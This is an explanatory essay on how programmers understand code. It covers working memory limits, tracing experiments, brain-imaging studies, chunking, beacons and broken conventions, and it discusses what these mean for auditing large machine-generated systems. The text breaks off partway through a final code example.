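# Human limits in understanding programs, and what they mean for auditing very large machine-written code

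## What is the difference between code that can be read and code that is understood?

Program comprehension means working out what a computer program does, how and why, well enough for a given task. It is also the name of the research field that has studied how programmers do this since the 1970s. Wyrich (2023), in *Source Code Comprehension*, cites a field study in which 78 professionals at two Chinese companies spent about 58 percent of their time on program comprehension. For most of the field's history, people had to understand code that other people had written. Machines now write a large share of new code, sometimes in systems of a million lines or more, and it is unclear how much a person can learn by examining such a system.

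Part of the answer turns on a distinction that everyday talk of "open" or "clean" code blurs. Readable code is code whose text a competent programmer can follow line by line. Understood code is code that some actual person can correctly explain, and whose behaviour that person can predict well enough to plan changes. The two come apart even in ten lines, here in the programming language Python:

```python
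from datetime import date, timedelta
def serial_to_date(serial):
    if serial < 1:
        raise ValueError("serial must be 1 or more")
    if serial == 60:
        return "1900-02-29"
    if serial > 60:
        serial = serial - 1
    day = date(1899, 12, 31) + timedelta(days=serial)
    return day.isoformat()
```

Any programmer can read this code. It takes a whole number and rejects anything below 1. For 60, it returns the text "1900-02-29". For any other number, it subtracts one if the number is above 60, then counts that many days forward from 31 December 1899 and returns the date it reaches.

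The names suggest that the code converts numbers to dates, but 1900 had no 29 February, so the code appears to contain a mistake. It makes sense only to someone who knows that Excel stores each date as a count of days, and that the count includes that nonexistent day. Microsoft's *Excel incorrectly assumes that the year 1900 is a leap year* describes the behaviour and defends keeping it.

Understanding code includes knowing what breaks if a line changes. Suppose a programmer who knows that 1900 was not a leap year deletes the four lines that deal with 60. Every date from 1 March 1900 onwards then comes out a day late. For example, the number 45000, which Excel displays as 15 March 2023, becomes 16 March. Microsoft expects similar damage from correcting Excel itself. Almost all dates in existing worksheets would shift by a day, some formulas would return different weekdays, and Excel's day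 numbers would no longer match those of other programs. Leaving the error in place only makes weekdays wrong for dates before March 1900, which few people use.

Understanding code also means knowing why it was written that way. Microsoft says the older spreadsheet Lotus 1-2-3 treated 1900 as a leap year because this made leap years easier to handle, and that Excel copied the error so users could move worksheets between the two programs. Windows Central's headline, *The Lotus guys probably figured it didn't matter to be wrong*, is a guess that the Lotus programmers knew about the error. Reading the ten lines of code can't show whether they did.

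Working programmers report getting stuck on the same kinds of questions this example raises. In *Hard-to-Answer Questions about Code*, LaToza and Myers asked 179 professional developers at Microsoft what hard-to-answer questions about code they had recently had, and sorted the replies into 94 distinct questions in 21 categories. The largest category was rationale, with 42 reports, including 15 of "Why wasn't it done this other way?" and 9 of "Was this intentional, accidental, or a hack?" Intent and implementation drew 32 reports, and the implications of a change drew 21. These numbers come from one company and from what people happened to remember, and LaToza and Myers warn against treating them as frequencies. They also found that research on programming tools had not addressed the rationale questions.

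### Basic terms

The ten lines are source code, the text of a program in a form that people can write and read. `serial_to_date` is a function, a named piece of a program that takes input and returns a result. `serial` and `day` are variables, names that stand for values while the program runs. Names matter only to human readers; the computer would produce the same dates if the function were called `f` and the variables `a` and `b`. A module is a file or group of files containing related code. A spreadsheet program might have a module for dates, and programmers elsewhere in the project would use its functions without reading the code inside them.

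Programmers usually measure the size of a system in lines of code. A million lines is a hundred thousand times the length of the example above, or 20,000 printed pages at fifty lines per page. The measure is crude, because a single line can be trivial or take an afternoon to understand, but lines are easy to count and good enough for comparing sizes.

A specification is a statement of what a program must do, separate from the code that does it. In the example, it might be "give the date that Excel displays for this number". The 29 February line meets that specification but would fail one that required real calendar dates. Nobody can tell from the code alone which specification applies.

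A synthesized system is software whose code a machine produced, either through automated search or with a language model. In automated search, people set a goal that a computer can score, such as right answers on a list of test cases, and the machine generates many candidate programs, keeping and varying the ones that score best. A language model, an AI system trained on vast amounts of text and code, writes the program in response to a request in ordinary language. The methods overlap, because some search systems get their candidates from a language model, but they tend to create different problems for readers. After a search, people know what the program scored but may have no idea how it works. A language model usually writes familiar-looking code, with sensible names and explanatory comments, so the risk is that readers think they understand it before they do.

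### What researchers mean by comprehension, and how they measure it

Researchers have studied program comprehension for some fifty years but have been slow to define it. Heinonen, Lehtelä and colleagues (2022), in *Synthesizing Research on Programmers' Mental Models of Programs, Tasks and Concepts*, reviewed 187 studies and reported no agreement on what it means to understand a program. The studies did share a core idea of a mental model as a person's internal picture of how a program works, which the person uses to explain and predict its behaviour.

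In 2023, Wyrich proposed defining source code comprehension as a person's deliberate attempt to infer what source code means, together with their "degree of accomplishment" in doing so. By this definition, understanding is a spectrum, and we place a person on it by comparing their mental model with the facts, in light of what they are trying to do. A complete model isn't always the goal, since someone hunting for one error needs a different picture from someone about to rewrite the whole module.

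Wyrich describes at least three sides to the "meaning" of code: what the code does, what it should do, and what its author intended. A reader of `serial_to_date` could know exactly what it does and nothing about the other two. Sulír, in *Program Comprehension*, writes that programmers often ask why code was done a certain way even when they understand it thoroughly, which treats the reason as separate from understanding. They disagree partly about what to call understanding, but a programmer who doesn't know why the 60 is there may well delete it, so anyone who has to change the code needs to understand the reason too.

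Nobody can observe a mental model directly, so experimenters give people tasks and infer how well they understand the code, most often from whether their answers are correct and how long they take. Five kinds of task are common, and each can be tried on the function above.

| Task | Applied to `serial_to_date` | What a correct answer can leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Write the function out again from memory | Whether 60 means anything to the person |
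| Tracing (running the code in one's head on a particular input) | Give the result for 61, which is 1 March 1900 | Why the code subtracts one |
| Summarising | Say in a sentence what the function does | What would break after a change |
| Finding defects | Decide whether the 29 February line is an error | How the odd day got into the count |
| Modifying | Make the function accept times of day as well | Which other modules rely on it |

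Some studies measure understanding by asking people how well they understood the code. Wyrich illustrates the weakness of this method with an invented museum visitor who is not a programmer, looks at a framed page of code for half a minute, and happily says he understands it.

Objective tasks are also imperfect measures of understanding. The computer scientist Dror Feitelson warns that participants may use shortcuts to complete a task without understanding the code. According to Wyrich, the few studies that compare common measures of comprehension overwhelmingly find that the measures do not correlate. So a person who traces code well may summarise it badly, and an experiment that used only one of these tasks would not reveal the difference.

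Bartl, Wyrich and colleagues (2026), in *A Facet-Based Perspective on Code Comprehension Task Design for Empirical Research*, wrote twelve tasks for graduate students who knew basic Python. Some were meant to test attention to individual statements, some a grasp of the whole program, some judgement of the code's quality, and several a combination of these. When 34 participants tried them, many of the tasks meant to require an overall view elicited mostly line-by-line reading. Ten of the twelve needed revision. If the researchers had used the unrevised tasks to evaluate a course in abstraction, they might have concluded that the course did nothing, even though they had never measured abstraction. The study was small and used small programs, but it was designed by specialists taking unusual care. It seems wise, then, to interpret any result about "comprehension" in light of the task used to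 measure it.

### Available, readable, understandable, understood

Someone who calls a system open to inspection may mean that its code is available, that the code is readable, that a person could understand it given enough time, or that someone does understand it. Each of these can be true without the next being true.

Code can be available but unreadable. Many websites send a program to the visitor's browser, and anyone can display its full text. Before publishing the program, though, developers commonly make the file smaller with a tool that removes comments and line breaks and shortens names to a letter or two. A programmer would have to reconstruct much of what the tool removed before they could follow the code.

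Readable code can in turn resist understanding, even when it is tiny:

```python
def steps_to_one(n):
    steps = 0
    while n != 1:
        n = n // 2 if n % 2 == 0 else 3 * n + 1
        steps = steps + 1
    return steps
```

The function halves an even number, triples an odd one and adds one, and repeats until it reaches 1. Starting from 27, it takes 111 steps. The Collatz conjecture, which Lothar Collatz introduced in 1937, is that the function reaches 1 from every positive whole number. Computers have confirmed this for all numbers up to about 2.36 × 10²¹. ProofAtlas, a website where AI agents work on open mathematical problems, has a proof from September 2026 that a fixed share of starting numbers reach 1 quickly, but lists the full conjecture as open. On 1 December, theHigherGeometer (2026) suggested it as perhaps the hardest open conjecture that is simple to explain. A proof may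 come and let people understand the function, but after almost ninety years nobody has settled whether its six lines always finish.

The most common failure is that a person could understand the code, but nobody has. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) describes software teams working with coding agents, AI programs that write and change code on their own. The agents produced code faster than anyone could review it. Because the code ran, the teams accepted it and knowingly put off understanding it, and when something broke, some of them handed the repair back to an agent. The study calls this comprehension debt. A broader term, cognitive debt, covers any gap between what the people working on a system understand about it and what their work requires them to understand. The teams also found the generated code hard to follow, so lack of time is not the whole explanation, but they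 had postponed trying to understand it rather than tried and failed.

Wyrich similarly distinguishes readability and comprehensibility, which are properties of code, from comprehension, which is a property of a person. Readability concerns the text itself, and some researchers have built formulas to score it. Comprehensibility is how well people can understand the code, and there is evidence that it does not always go together with readability.

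### Who understands it, when, and for what purpose

A claim that code is understood is incomplete unless it says who understands it. The author is the obvious person to name, but this is less helpful when the code is generated. In the interviews for *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), every participant reported that they generally understood generated code less well than code they wrote themselves.

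A claim that code is understood must also say when. Wyrich models comprehension as a mental state at a particular time, which gives way to other states as the person reads, tests guesses and revises them. Understanding can also be lost. Suppose the one programmer who knows about Lotus 1-2-3 leaves the company in June. In July, nobody there understands `serial_to_date`, even though its code hasn't changed. It is common for such knowledge to exist only in programmers' memories. In two surveys and eleven interviews, LaToza, Venolia and DeLine found that developers spent great effort recovering knowledge about code by exploring it and interrupting teammates, then kept what they found only in their own memory. The computer scientist Peter Naur went further and held that a program essentially is a theory in the heads of its programmers. The code may change too, leaving someone who understood last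 year's version with a mental model of code the company no longer runs.

What counts as understanding also depends on the purpose. Sulír assumes that no programmer can understand all of a complicated system, and that people therefore understand parts of it as they need them. This is often sensible, but it has a drawback. In a 1987 experiment that Wyrich describes, some programmers traced how data moved through the entire program before changing it, while others read only what seemed relevant. Those who traced the whole program were more successful at making the change. The others had understood enough for the task as they saw it, but they had misjudged what it required.

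An audit is an examination of a system by people who did not produce it, meant to support a definite claim about it. One such claim would be that `serial_to_date` gives the same date as Excel for every whole number from 1 to 2,958,465, which represents the last day Excel supports. An auditor could establish this by running both programs on all those numbers and comparing the results, without having heard of Lotus. To support the claim that the company's programmers can safely change the function, the auditor would have to question them about the version in use that day.

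## How much of a program can a person hold in mind?

To trace a program mentally, a person has to remember things the text doesn't show, such as the current value of each variable and where to resume when a function finishes. People keep this in working memory, which holds the small amount of information they are using at the moment. Psychologists measured its limits with digits and words long before anyone tested programmers. Their two best-known estimates of its capacity are four and seven items.

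### Seven items or four

The seven comes from *The Magical Number Seven* (Miller, 1956), which argued that people's memory for a list they have just heard depends on the number of items and hardly at all on how much information each item carries. A random digit carries about 3.3 bits of information (one bit settles a yes-or-no question), and a random English word about 10. People can repeat about seven digits, or 23 bits. They can repeat about five words, although a fixed limit of 23 bits would allow only two or three. With only zeros and ones, they can repeat about nine. Miller called each unit a chunk, meaning anything a person has learned to treat as one thing, so a familiar word counts as one chunk however many sounds it contains.

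The number seven also appeared in experiments on judging the size of a single quantity and on counting dots at a glance, but Miller warned against treating these as the same limit.

The lower estimate comes from *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (Cowan, 2001), which treats Miller's seven as a rough figure and partly a rhetorical device. People who hear a list of digits usually repeat it to themselves and group the digits into chunks, so the experimenter can't tell how many chunks they are holding. Cowan collected experiments that prevented repetition and grouping, and they pointed to a limit of three to five chunks. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* illustrates the difference between digits and chunks with 9 1 7 0 3 1 2, which is seven unrelated digits, and 911 007 101 123, which is twelve digits but only four chunks to someone who recognises each group.

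Researchers still disagree about how much working memory can hold. *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* (Morra, Patella and Muscella, 2024) tests a four-unit model against a seven-unit one. Researchers also disagree about what limits it. According to *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity*, one school holds that memory has a fixed number of slots, and another that people spread a shared resource more thinly as items are added. If the second school is right, a person reading a program makes more and more mistakes as they try to hold more of it in mind, but never reaches a definite point at which memory is full.

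Capacity also varies with the material, from about eight digits to only one or two drawings of shaded cubes. Researchers therefore had to measure the capacity for program variables directly.

### Four experiments on tracing

*The Role of Working Memory in Program Tracing* (Crichton, Agrawala and Hanrahan, 2021) reports four experiments, each with 15 people recruited online who had passed a short test of tracing Python. The researchers told participants not to use pen and paper but had little way to enforce this.

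The first experiment tested memory alone. Participants saw ten assignments such as `x = 4`, for two seconds each, and then had to give the value of every variable in a random order. They recalled an average of 6.5 values when the variable names were single letters and 7.2 when they were common nouns, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Crichton and colleagues had expected about five, and suggest that the result was higher because nothing distracted participants between seeing the assignments and recalling them. Participants could also group the assignments, so the result doesn't contradict Cowan's figure of four. Recall varied greatly between people, and five of the fifteen participants averaged at least nine of the ten values with both kinds of name.

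In the second experiment, participants had to calculate as well as remember. They saw a program one line at a time, such as `b = t + x`, and gave the value of each new variable before the line disappeared. A trial ended at the first wrong answer, on average around line 8. Crichton and colleagues convert this to a capacity of 5.9 variables, which wasn't significantly below the 6.5 in the first experiment. This estimate probably understates memory capacity, because they counted every wrong answer as a memory failure, though 48 of the 101 errors looked like faulty arithmetic.

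The other 53 wrong answers would have been correct if one variable had held another's value. Suppose x is 7, t is 6 and b is 13, and a participant says that `x - b` is 1. The correct answer is −6, but `x - t` is 1. The participant seems to have remembered the numbers but attached t's value to b. These swaps typically came later in the program than the arithmetic errors, at a median of line 7 rather than 3.5. The scoring may partly explain this, because with more variables, more wrong answers will match a possible swap by chance. But Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, found a similar pattern with lists of words. As the lists grew longer, people increasingly confused the right word with another on the list, and very rarely with a word that wasn't there.

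Mixing up two remembered values is a troublesome error for someone checking code, because they have a number in mind and no reason to doubt it. Someone who has forgotten a value usually knows it and can look again.

The third experiment showed the whole program but blurred each line until the participant moved the mouse over it. This revealed the order in which people read the lines. In 45 percent of trials, participants started at the top and worked down, as a computer would. In the other 55 percent, they started from the last line, whose value they had to give, and looked up each variable as they needed it. Nine of the twelve participants included in the results each used one strategy at least 70 percent of the time.

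The two strategies require people to remember different things. Someone reading downwards has to remember values until they are needed. Someone reading from the end needs fewer values at once but has to remember which sum they were in the middle of and which half of it they had already done. Crichton and colleagues counted each return to a line as a sign of forgetting, and by that measure the second group forgot more, with 1.37 more returns per line. They returned mostly to lines containing sums, which suggests they had lost their place. The researchers had also predicted that people reading downwards would mainly forget the simple values at the top, but these people too went back slightly more often to the sums. The measure is imprecise, because people who can look back freely may decide not to memorise anything.

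The fourth experiment split the program into functions and showed them one at a time. Participants chose which to view from a row of randomly ordered buttons. Neither strategy now led to more returns than the other. In 54 percent of trials, participants didn't start with the function whose value they had to find. They seemed to click through all the functions, remember what they could and assemble an answer at the end, which the researchers found "somewhat bewildering".

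All four experiments used small whole numbers, variables that never changed once set, and programs that served no purpose. Real code has loops, text and lists, which may be harder to hold in mind, but it also has familiar patterns that help.

### Tracing a program that overfills memory

The following program has three short functions, and each of the first two calls the next:

```python
def outer(x, y):
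    z = x + y
    return z - middle(y, x) + x

def middle(x, y):
    z = x - y
    return inner(z, x) + z - y

def inner(x, y):
    return y - x + 1

print(outer(2, 5))
```

Each function has its own `x`, `y` and `z`, and the calls pass them on in a different order. The count in the table is the number of values the reader will need again plus the number of places where a function is paused until a call returns.

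| Step | What happens | What the reader must keep in mind | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `outer` starts | x = 2, y = 5 | 2 |
| 2 | `outer` works out z | x = 2, y = 5, z = 7 | 3 |
| 3 | `middle` starts | outer: x = 2, z = 7, place; middle: x = 5, y = 2 | 5 |
| 4 | `middle` works out z | as in step 3, and z = 3 in middle | 6 |
| 5 | `inner` starts | outer: x = 2, z = 7, place; middle: y = 2, z = 3, place; inner: x = 3, y = 5 | 8 |
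| 6 | `inner` returns 3 | outer: x = 2, z = 7, place; middle: y = 2, z = 3; the answer 3 | 6 |
| 7 | `middle` returns 4 | outer: x = 2, z = 7; the answer 4 | 3 |
| 8 | `outer` returns 5 | the answer 5 | 1 |

The load exceeds Cowan's limit of four items at step 3. At step 4 it reaches the limit of about six variables that people could remember while calculating, and at step 5 it exceeds seven, even though the program's functions contain only five lines in total. Counting a place as one item is an assumption, because Crichton and colleagues measured capacity only for values. Without the places, step 5 still involves six values, including two different ones called `x` and two called `z`. A reader who uses the `x` from `inner` at step 8 gets 6, which looks as reasonable as the correct answer, 5.

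A practised reader could cut the peak from eight items to four by simplifying the work that remains at two steps. At step 3, `outer` only has to compute 7 minus the answer plus 2, which is 9 minus the answer. At step 5, `middle` only has to add 1 to whatever comes back. This is a small example of chunking, the main way experienced programmers work around the limit.

### What brain scans add

These experiments infer memory load from mistakes. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) instead detects changes in blood oxygen that follow activity in a part of the brain. Siegmund and colleagues published early work applying it to programmers in 2014, and *A Look into Programmers' Heads*, by Peitek, Siegmund and colleagues, extended the analysis. Seventeen students lay in a scanner and worked out what twelve Java programs, the longest of them 18 lines, would print. They had a minute for each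 program. For comparison, they also searched similar code for errors they could find without understanding it, such as mismatched brackets. Working out the output produced more activity than finding these errors in five areas on the left side of the brain, which earlier research had linked to working memory, attention and language. A repeat with 11 new participants clearly found three of the five again.

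Many brain areas take part in several kinds of thinking, so activity in an area that is often busy during reading doesn't prove that people understand code as they understand language. In *Comprehension of computer code relies primarily on domain-general executive brain regions*, Ivanova, Srikant and colleagues (2020) dealt with this by first locating the relevant areas in each participant. They used a task of remembering the positions of squares to find a network that people use for many kinds of demanding thought, and a reading task to find the language network. Participants then predicted the results of short programs and of the same problems written as ordinary sentences. Twenty-four people did this in Python, and nineteen in ScratchJr, a language for young children that uses pictures in place of text.

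In both groups, the general reasoning network responded more strongly to code than to the matching sentences, while the language network responded more strongly to the sentences. The language network responded weakly to Python, and no more to ScratchJr than to made-up words. Replacing English variable names with Japanese ones did not change its response, even in people who knew no Japanese, perhaps because nobody needed the names to find the answer. *Computer code comprehension shares neural resources with formal logical inference* reports a similar result for 15 programmers with at least five years' experience, in whom brain activity for code overlapped most with activity for formal logic.

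Other evidence suggests that people process code somewhat as they process prose. *How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?* (2025) describes an experiment in which Kuo and Prat recorded electrical activity from programmers' scalps. Errors of grammar and meaning in code produced the same types of response as errors in ordinary text. These results are compatible with the earlier findings, because scalp recordings show when the brain responds much better than they show where. Reading code may involve some of the same steps as reading prose while relying mainly on different brain areas.

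Ivanova and colleagues found no brain area devoted to code. Every area outside the visual system that responded to programs also responded when participants had to remember squares. So there is no sign of a separate store for programs that would escape the ordinary limits of working memory. However, most participants had been programming for only a few years, and the result might differ for people with long experience.

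Researchers have also used brain scans to test complexity metrics, formulas that score how complicated code is from its text. Peitek and colleagues compared four metrics with activity in three brain areas that become less active when people concentrate. The more often a program passed information between its parts, the less active one of those areas became, with a correlation of −0.59. The number of lines showed almost no relationship. But the data-flow result was the only one of twelve comparisons to reach statistical significance, which could easily be luck, and the researchers offer it as a hypothesis. *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026) reports that later work again linked measures of data flow to activity in the areas involved in comprehension. This link fits the tracing example, where the difficulty comes from values moving between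 functions and hardly at all from length. The metrics are still poor substitutes for measuring people. In *Can EEG Be Adopted as a Neuroscience Reference*, a study of 26 programmers, brain activity agreed with how demanding participants found the code, and for some programs both differed considerably from the metrics.

The numbers for capacity come from the experiments on recall and tracing, since none of these studies measured how many items a person can hold. fMRI can show that brain activity accompanies a task, but not that it causes success or failure, and stronger activity doesn't necessarily mean greater effort. Researchers are also limited in what they can test, because participants have to lie still in the scanner, can't easily scroll or type, and tire after about an hour. Peitek and colleagues predict that comprehension will suffer once a program has more variables than working memory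 can hold, but they didn't test this.

### Do notes, debuggers and screens remove the limit?

Programmers rarely work from memory. They have the code on a screen, and they can write things down or use a debugger, which pauses a running program and displays its current values. Crichton and colleagues acknowledge that many of their experiments would have gone very differently if participants had been allowed to take notes.

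The objection is right for a single trace. A debugger paused inside `inner` would show all eight items from step 5, including the two unfinished calls, and would never swap two values. The computer can also run the program and print 5. Even simple displays should help. Crichton and colleagues recommend two programming tools for the two kinds of reader in their third experiment, one that lists the variables available at the current line and another that draws lines from a variable to every place that uses it. They didn't test whether either tool reduces errors.

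Having the code on a screen helps less on its own. In the third experiment, participants could see any line by moving the mouse, and those who looked up values as they needed them kept going back over the same lines. They had to remember less about the values but more about where they were in the code. In the fourth, participants could open any function with one click, but nothing showed which functions used which, and many participants opened them all, which is workable when there are only a handful.

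People using tools must still decide what to look up. In the tracing example, the result is always `3*x - 1`, whatever `y` is, so `outer(2, 5)` and `outer(2, 100)` both return 5. A debugger shows every value in a run but doesn't reveal this pattern, because `y` is part of the calculation at every stage and cancels out only at the end. A person can settle whether `y` matters with a few lines of algebra, or get strong evidence by trying several values, but first has to think of the question.

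Questions about all possible inputs also load memory differently, because the reader has to keep track of conditions, such as "x is above zero here", and what follows from them. Crichton and colleagues expect this to be harder than following particular numbers, though they tested only the numbers. The reader can write the conditions down, but only after recognising which ones matter. In the 1987 experiment on changing a program, the programmers who read only what seemed relevant could have read the rest, but they didn't know they needed to.

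## How do experienced programmers read beyond the limits of memory?

Experienced programmers regularly work on functions much longer than the ones that overfilled memory in the tracing example. They know many patterns and can hold several lines of familiar code in memory as a single chunk. Their working memory doesn't seem to be larger than other people's. Researchers first showed how much chunking matters in studies of chess players.

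### From chess positions to lines of code

Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, showed a position to a chess master, a good amateur and a beginner for five seconds, then asked them to set it up again from memory. For positions from the middle of real games, with 24 to 26 pieces on the board, the master placed about 16 correctly, the amateur 8 and the beginner 4. When Chase and Simon put the pieces on random squares, the master lost this advantage, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done with real positions.

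Three players is a small sample, but the psychologist Adriaan de Groot had already found the same pattern in other masters and weaker players. Chase and Simon concluded that masters have ordinary memories but see related pieces as groups, or chunks. If a master has room for about five chunks and remembers more than 20 pieces, each chunk must contain four or five pieces. They also suggested that working memory holds only a label for each chunk, which the player uses to recall the details from long-term memory.

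Shneiderman (1976) tried a similar test with code in *Exploratory Experiments in Programmer Behavior*. Participants had three minutes to memorise a page of FORTRAN, an early programming language, and four minutes to write it out. They did this once with a working 20-line program and once with 17 shuffled lines from a different program.

| Group | People | Lines correct, working program | Lines correct, shuffled program |
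|---|---|---|---|
| No programming experience | 42 | 7.1 | 4.1 |
| Finishing a first course | 10 | 10.2 | 4.6 |
| Taking further courses | 18 | 12.7 | 5.4 |
| Graduate students and faculty | 9 | 17.3 | 6.4 |

The most experienced group remembered 10.2 more lines of the working program than the non-programmers did, but only 2.3 more lines of the shuffled one.

Critics objected that the two listings came from different programs, so Shneiderman repeated the test with a single 74-line program, in working order and shuffled. The effect was weaker. Experienced graduate students recalled 24.8 lines of the working version and 18.9 of the shuffled one, while non-programmers recalled 13.1 and 10.1. The graduate students' lead shrank only from about twelve lines to about nine. Shneiderman attributes the weaker effect to the program's many near-identical lines, which people could write down without remembering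 their position. Programmers can also remember a line of FORTRAN as one unit even when it is out of place. So chunks of several lines explain some of the experts' advantage in recalling code, but probably not all of it.

Shneiderman and Mayer (1979) report in *Syntactic/Semantic Interactions in Programmer Behavior* that when experienced programmers in the first experiment made mistakes recalling a program, they often wrote one that did the same thing but had some lines in a different order, or a different name for a variable everywhere it appeared. Someone recalling the text word for word would be unlikely to rename a variable consistently, so these programmers had apparently remembered what the code did and written new code to do it.

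### Reading from the bottom up

Shneiderman and Mayer proposed that people understand a program by working out what small groups of lines do, then combining these groups into larger ones until they have covered the whole program. This is bottom-up reading. The following function can be read in this way:

```python
def f(a):
    for i in range(len(a)):
        for j in range(len(a) - 1):
            if a[j] > a[j + 1]:
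                t = a[j]
                a[j] = a[j + 1]
                a[j + 1] = t
    return a
```

Here `a` is a list of numbers, `len(a)` is its length, and `a[j]` is the number at position `j`. A reader starting with the innermost lines might group them like this:

| Code the reader has covered | What the reader can now remember |
|---|---|
| The three lines that use `t` | Swap two neighbouring numbers |
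| Those lines and the `if` | Put two neighbours in order |
| The inner loop, which changes `j` | Go along the list once, moving the largest number to the end |
| The outer loop, which changes `i` | Repeat until the whole list is in order |

By the end, the reader can forget `i`, `j` and `t` and remember only that `f` sorts a list. The third row is the hardest, because no line refers to the largest number. A beginner may follow every line and still not see that the largest number moves to the end. An experienced programmer has probably seen this method, called bubble sort, before and doesn't have to work it out.

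Programmers can make chunking easier by dividing a program into functions that each have a clear purpose. Shneiderman and Mayer report a test in which 30 students each read one of three versions of a program. Average comprehension scores were 89.5 out of 100 when the program was divided by purpose, 77.3 when it was undivided and 67.9 when it was divided arbitrarily. The differences narrowly missed statistical significance, and a second group of students, who had little practice with functions, scored highest on the undivided version. But the results fit the theory, since a reader can't replace a function with a short description of its purpose if the function has no clear purpose.

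### Reading from the top down

Readers often have a rough idea of what code is for before they look at it. The researcher Ruven Brooks argued that understanding starts with this kind of guess. Von Mayrhauser and Vans explain in *Program Comprehension During Software Maintenance and Evolution* that, in Brooks's theory, readers divide the first guess into more detailed ones until they can check each against particular lines of code.

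Suppose the function `f` appears in an online shop's program under the name `sort_prices`. The reader guesses that it sorts prices and expects to find a comparison, a swap and some repetition. They see the swap in the three lines that use `t`, notice that it is inside two loops, and accept the guess. The swap and the word `sort` in the name are both beacons, features of code that signal its purpose to an experienced reader. This reader has reached the same conclusion as the bottom-up reader, but may never have worked out why the loops put every number in its place.

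Brooks describes three ways for a guess to fail. The reader may find no code that matches it, as when a function called `sort_prices` never compares two prices. The same code may fit more than one guess. In `sort_prices`, only the `>` sign shows whether the cheapest or the most expensive item comes first, because the loops and swap would look the same either way. Or the guess may leave some code unexplained, such as a line that changes a price to zero.

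Von Mayrhauser and Vans combined the two approaches in a model in which readers can switch between them at any time. A programmer reading unfamiliar code line by line might see a swap, guess that the code sorts something, and look for the comparison. If they find a line they don't recognise, they go back to building up from the details. The model has three linked parts, which cover the order in which the code runs, what it does to things in the world, and its overall purpose. For example, a reader connects the line `pcboards = pcboards - sold` with a warehouse that now has fewer circuit boards.

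Other studies also found that programmers switch between approaches. *Extended Online Appendix*, a summary of research on program comprehension, describes work by Shaft and Vessey in which professional programmers tended to read top-down when they knew the subject of a program and bottom-up when they didn't, though some used the same approach regardless. Fekete and Porkoláb (2020), in *A comprehensive review on software comprehension models*, conclude that developers rarely follow one fixed method and usually do whatever seems useful at the time.

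The combined model describes this behaviour well, but it is a weak theory because it allows a reader to switch at any moment, so hardly any observation could prove it wrong. Most of the evidence also comes from small programs. When von Mayrhauser and Vans surveyed the experiments in 1995, only one had used a program of more than 40,000 lines.

### What happens when code breaks the conventions?

A reader can confirm a guess quickly only if the code looks the way they expect. In *Empirical Studies of Programming Knowledge*, Soloway and Ehrlich attribute these expectations to two kinds of knowledge. A programming plan is a stock way of doing a common job, such as keeping a running total. Rules of discourse are conventions for combining plans into a program, such as leaving out code that does nothing and not giving one piece of code a second job that readers won't notice. In two studies, they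 found evidence that experts rely on both plans and rules, even though a computer will run a program that breaks the rules.

A related experiment shows how much difference a broken convention can make. Soloway, Ehrlich and Gold (1983), in *Reading A Program Is Like Reading A Story (Well, Almost)*, asked students with at least two semesters of programming to fill in a missing line. They didn't tell the students that the program calculated an average, or that the number 99999 marked the end of the input. Half the students saw a version in which the loop checked for 99999 and left it out of the total. The others saw a version that would look like this in Python:

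```python
total = -99999
count = ____
while True:
    number = int(input())
    total = total + number
    count = count + 1
    if number == 99999:
        break
average = total / count
```

This loop adds 99999 to the total and counts it as one of the numbers before it stops. The total therefore has to start at −99999 and the count at −1 to cancel these additions. In the ordinary version, both start at 0.

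Of the 47 students who saw the ordinary version, 37 gave the right answer. Only 3 of the 44 who saw the unusual version did, although it was shorter and had fewer nested parts. Those three averaged 4.0 minutes, while the 41 who got it wrong averaged 2.4, about as long as students took to complete the ordinary version correctly. Soloway and colleagues don't list the wrong answers, but the timing suggests that many students recognised a familiar averaging loop and wrote the usual 0 without tracing it.

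The unusual version also required more reasoning, so the broken convention may not explain the whole drop from 79 to 7 percent. Because no beginners took part, the experiment can't show how much of their advantage the more advanced students lost. Shneiderman's recall tests did compare experts with beginners. When the lines were shuffled, experts lost more than three quarters of their lead in the first test and about a quarter in the second. But shuffled code isn't a working program, and recalling code is different from explaining it.

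Experience alone may not give programmers the same plans. *Extended Online Appendix* describes a study by Davies in which, among programmers with similar experience, those who had also worked on program design recalled more plans. It also reports that Vessey found great variation in how programmers organised their knowledge and no sign of standard scripts. Code that looks conventional to one experienced reader may therefore be unfamiliar to another with different training.

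### Who uses beacons?

Susan Wiedenbeck tested beacons by giving beginners and advanced programmers programs in which the beacons were either visible or disguised. According to *Extended Online Appendix*, the advanced programmers relied on beacons more and used them better. Beacons also meant that people didn't have to study a program as closely or run as much of it in their heads.

Researchers had mostly chosen the beacons in such studies by expert judgement. Crosby, Scholtz and Wiedenbeck (2002), in *The Roles Beacons Play in Comprehension for Novice and Expert Programmers*, instead tried to find out which lines people use as beacons. They chose binary search, a method of finding an item in a sorted list by repeatedly looking at the middle and discarding the half that can't contain it.

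In their first experiment, 45 people rated how likely individual lines were to come from a binary search program. Beginners seemed to distinguish less between the lines than experienced programmers did, although this difference wasn't statistically significant. The most advanced group rated the line that calculates the middle position lower than the intermediate group did. Crosby and colleagues suggest this is because the advanced group knew the same line could appear in other kinds of program.

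In the second, 30 intermediate and advanced programmers had to say which of three programs a line came from. The advanced group was only slightly more accurate, at 66 percent against 63, but clearly faster. Both groups did best on the two lines that contained the word `binarysearch`. People can get these lines right by reading the method's name, without recognising the method itself.

The third experiment used an eye tracker and is better evidence that experts notice more than just names. It compared nine students with one semester of experience to ten people with at least four years. After adjusting for the amount of text, Crosby and colleagues found that the experienced group looked most at the complex statements, which carry the most information about how the program works. The beginners divided their attention more evenly. Long looks can also mean a line is difficult, and all three experiments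 used the same method of searching. But the results support the idea that experienced readers choose where to look, which saves time only if they choose the right lines.

### When recognition goes wrong

The same shortcut can make an experienced reader miss an error. Suppose someone changes one digit in the sorting function, so that the inner loop begins like this:

```python
for j in range(len(a) - 2):
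```

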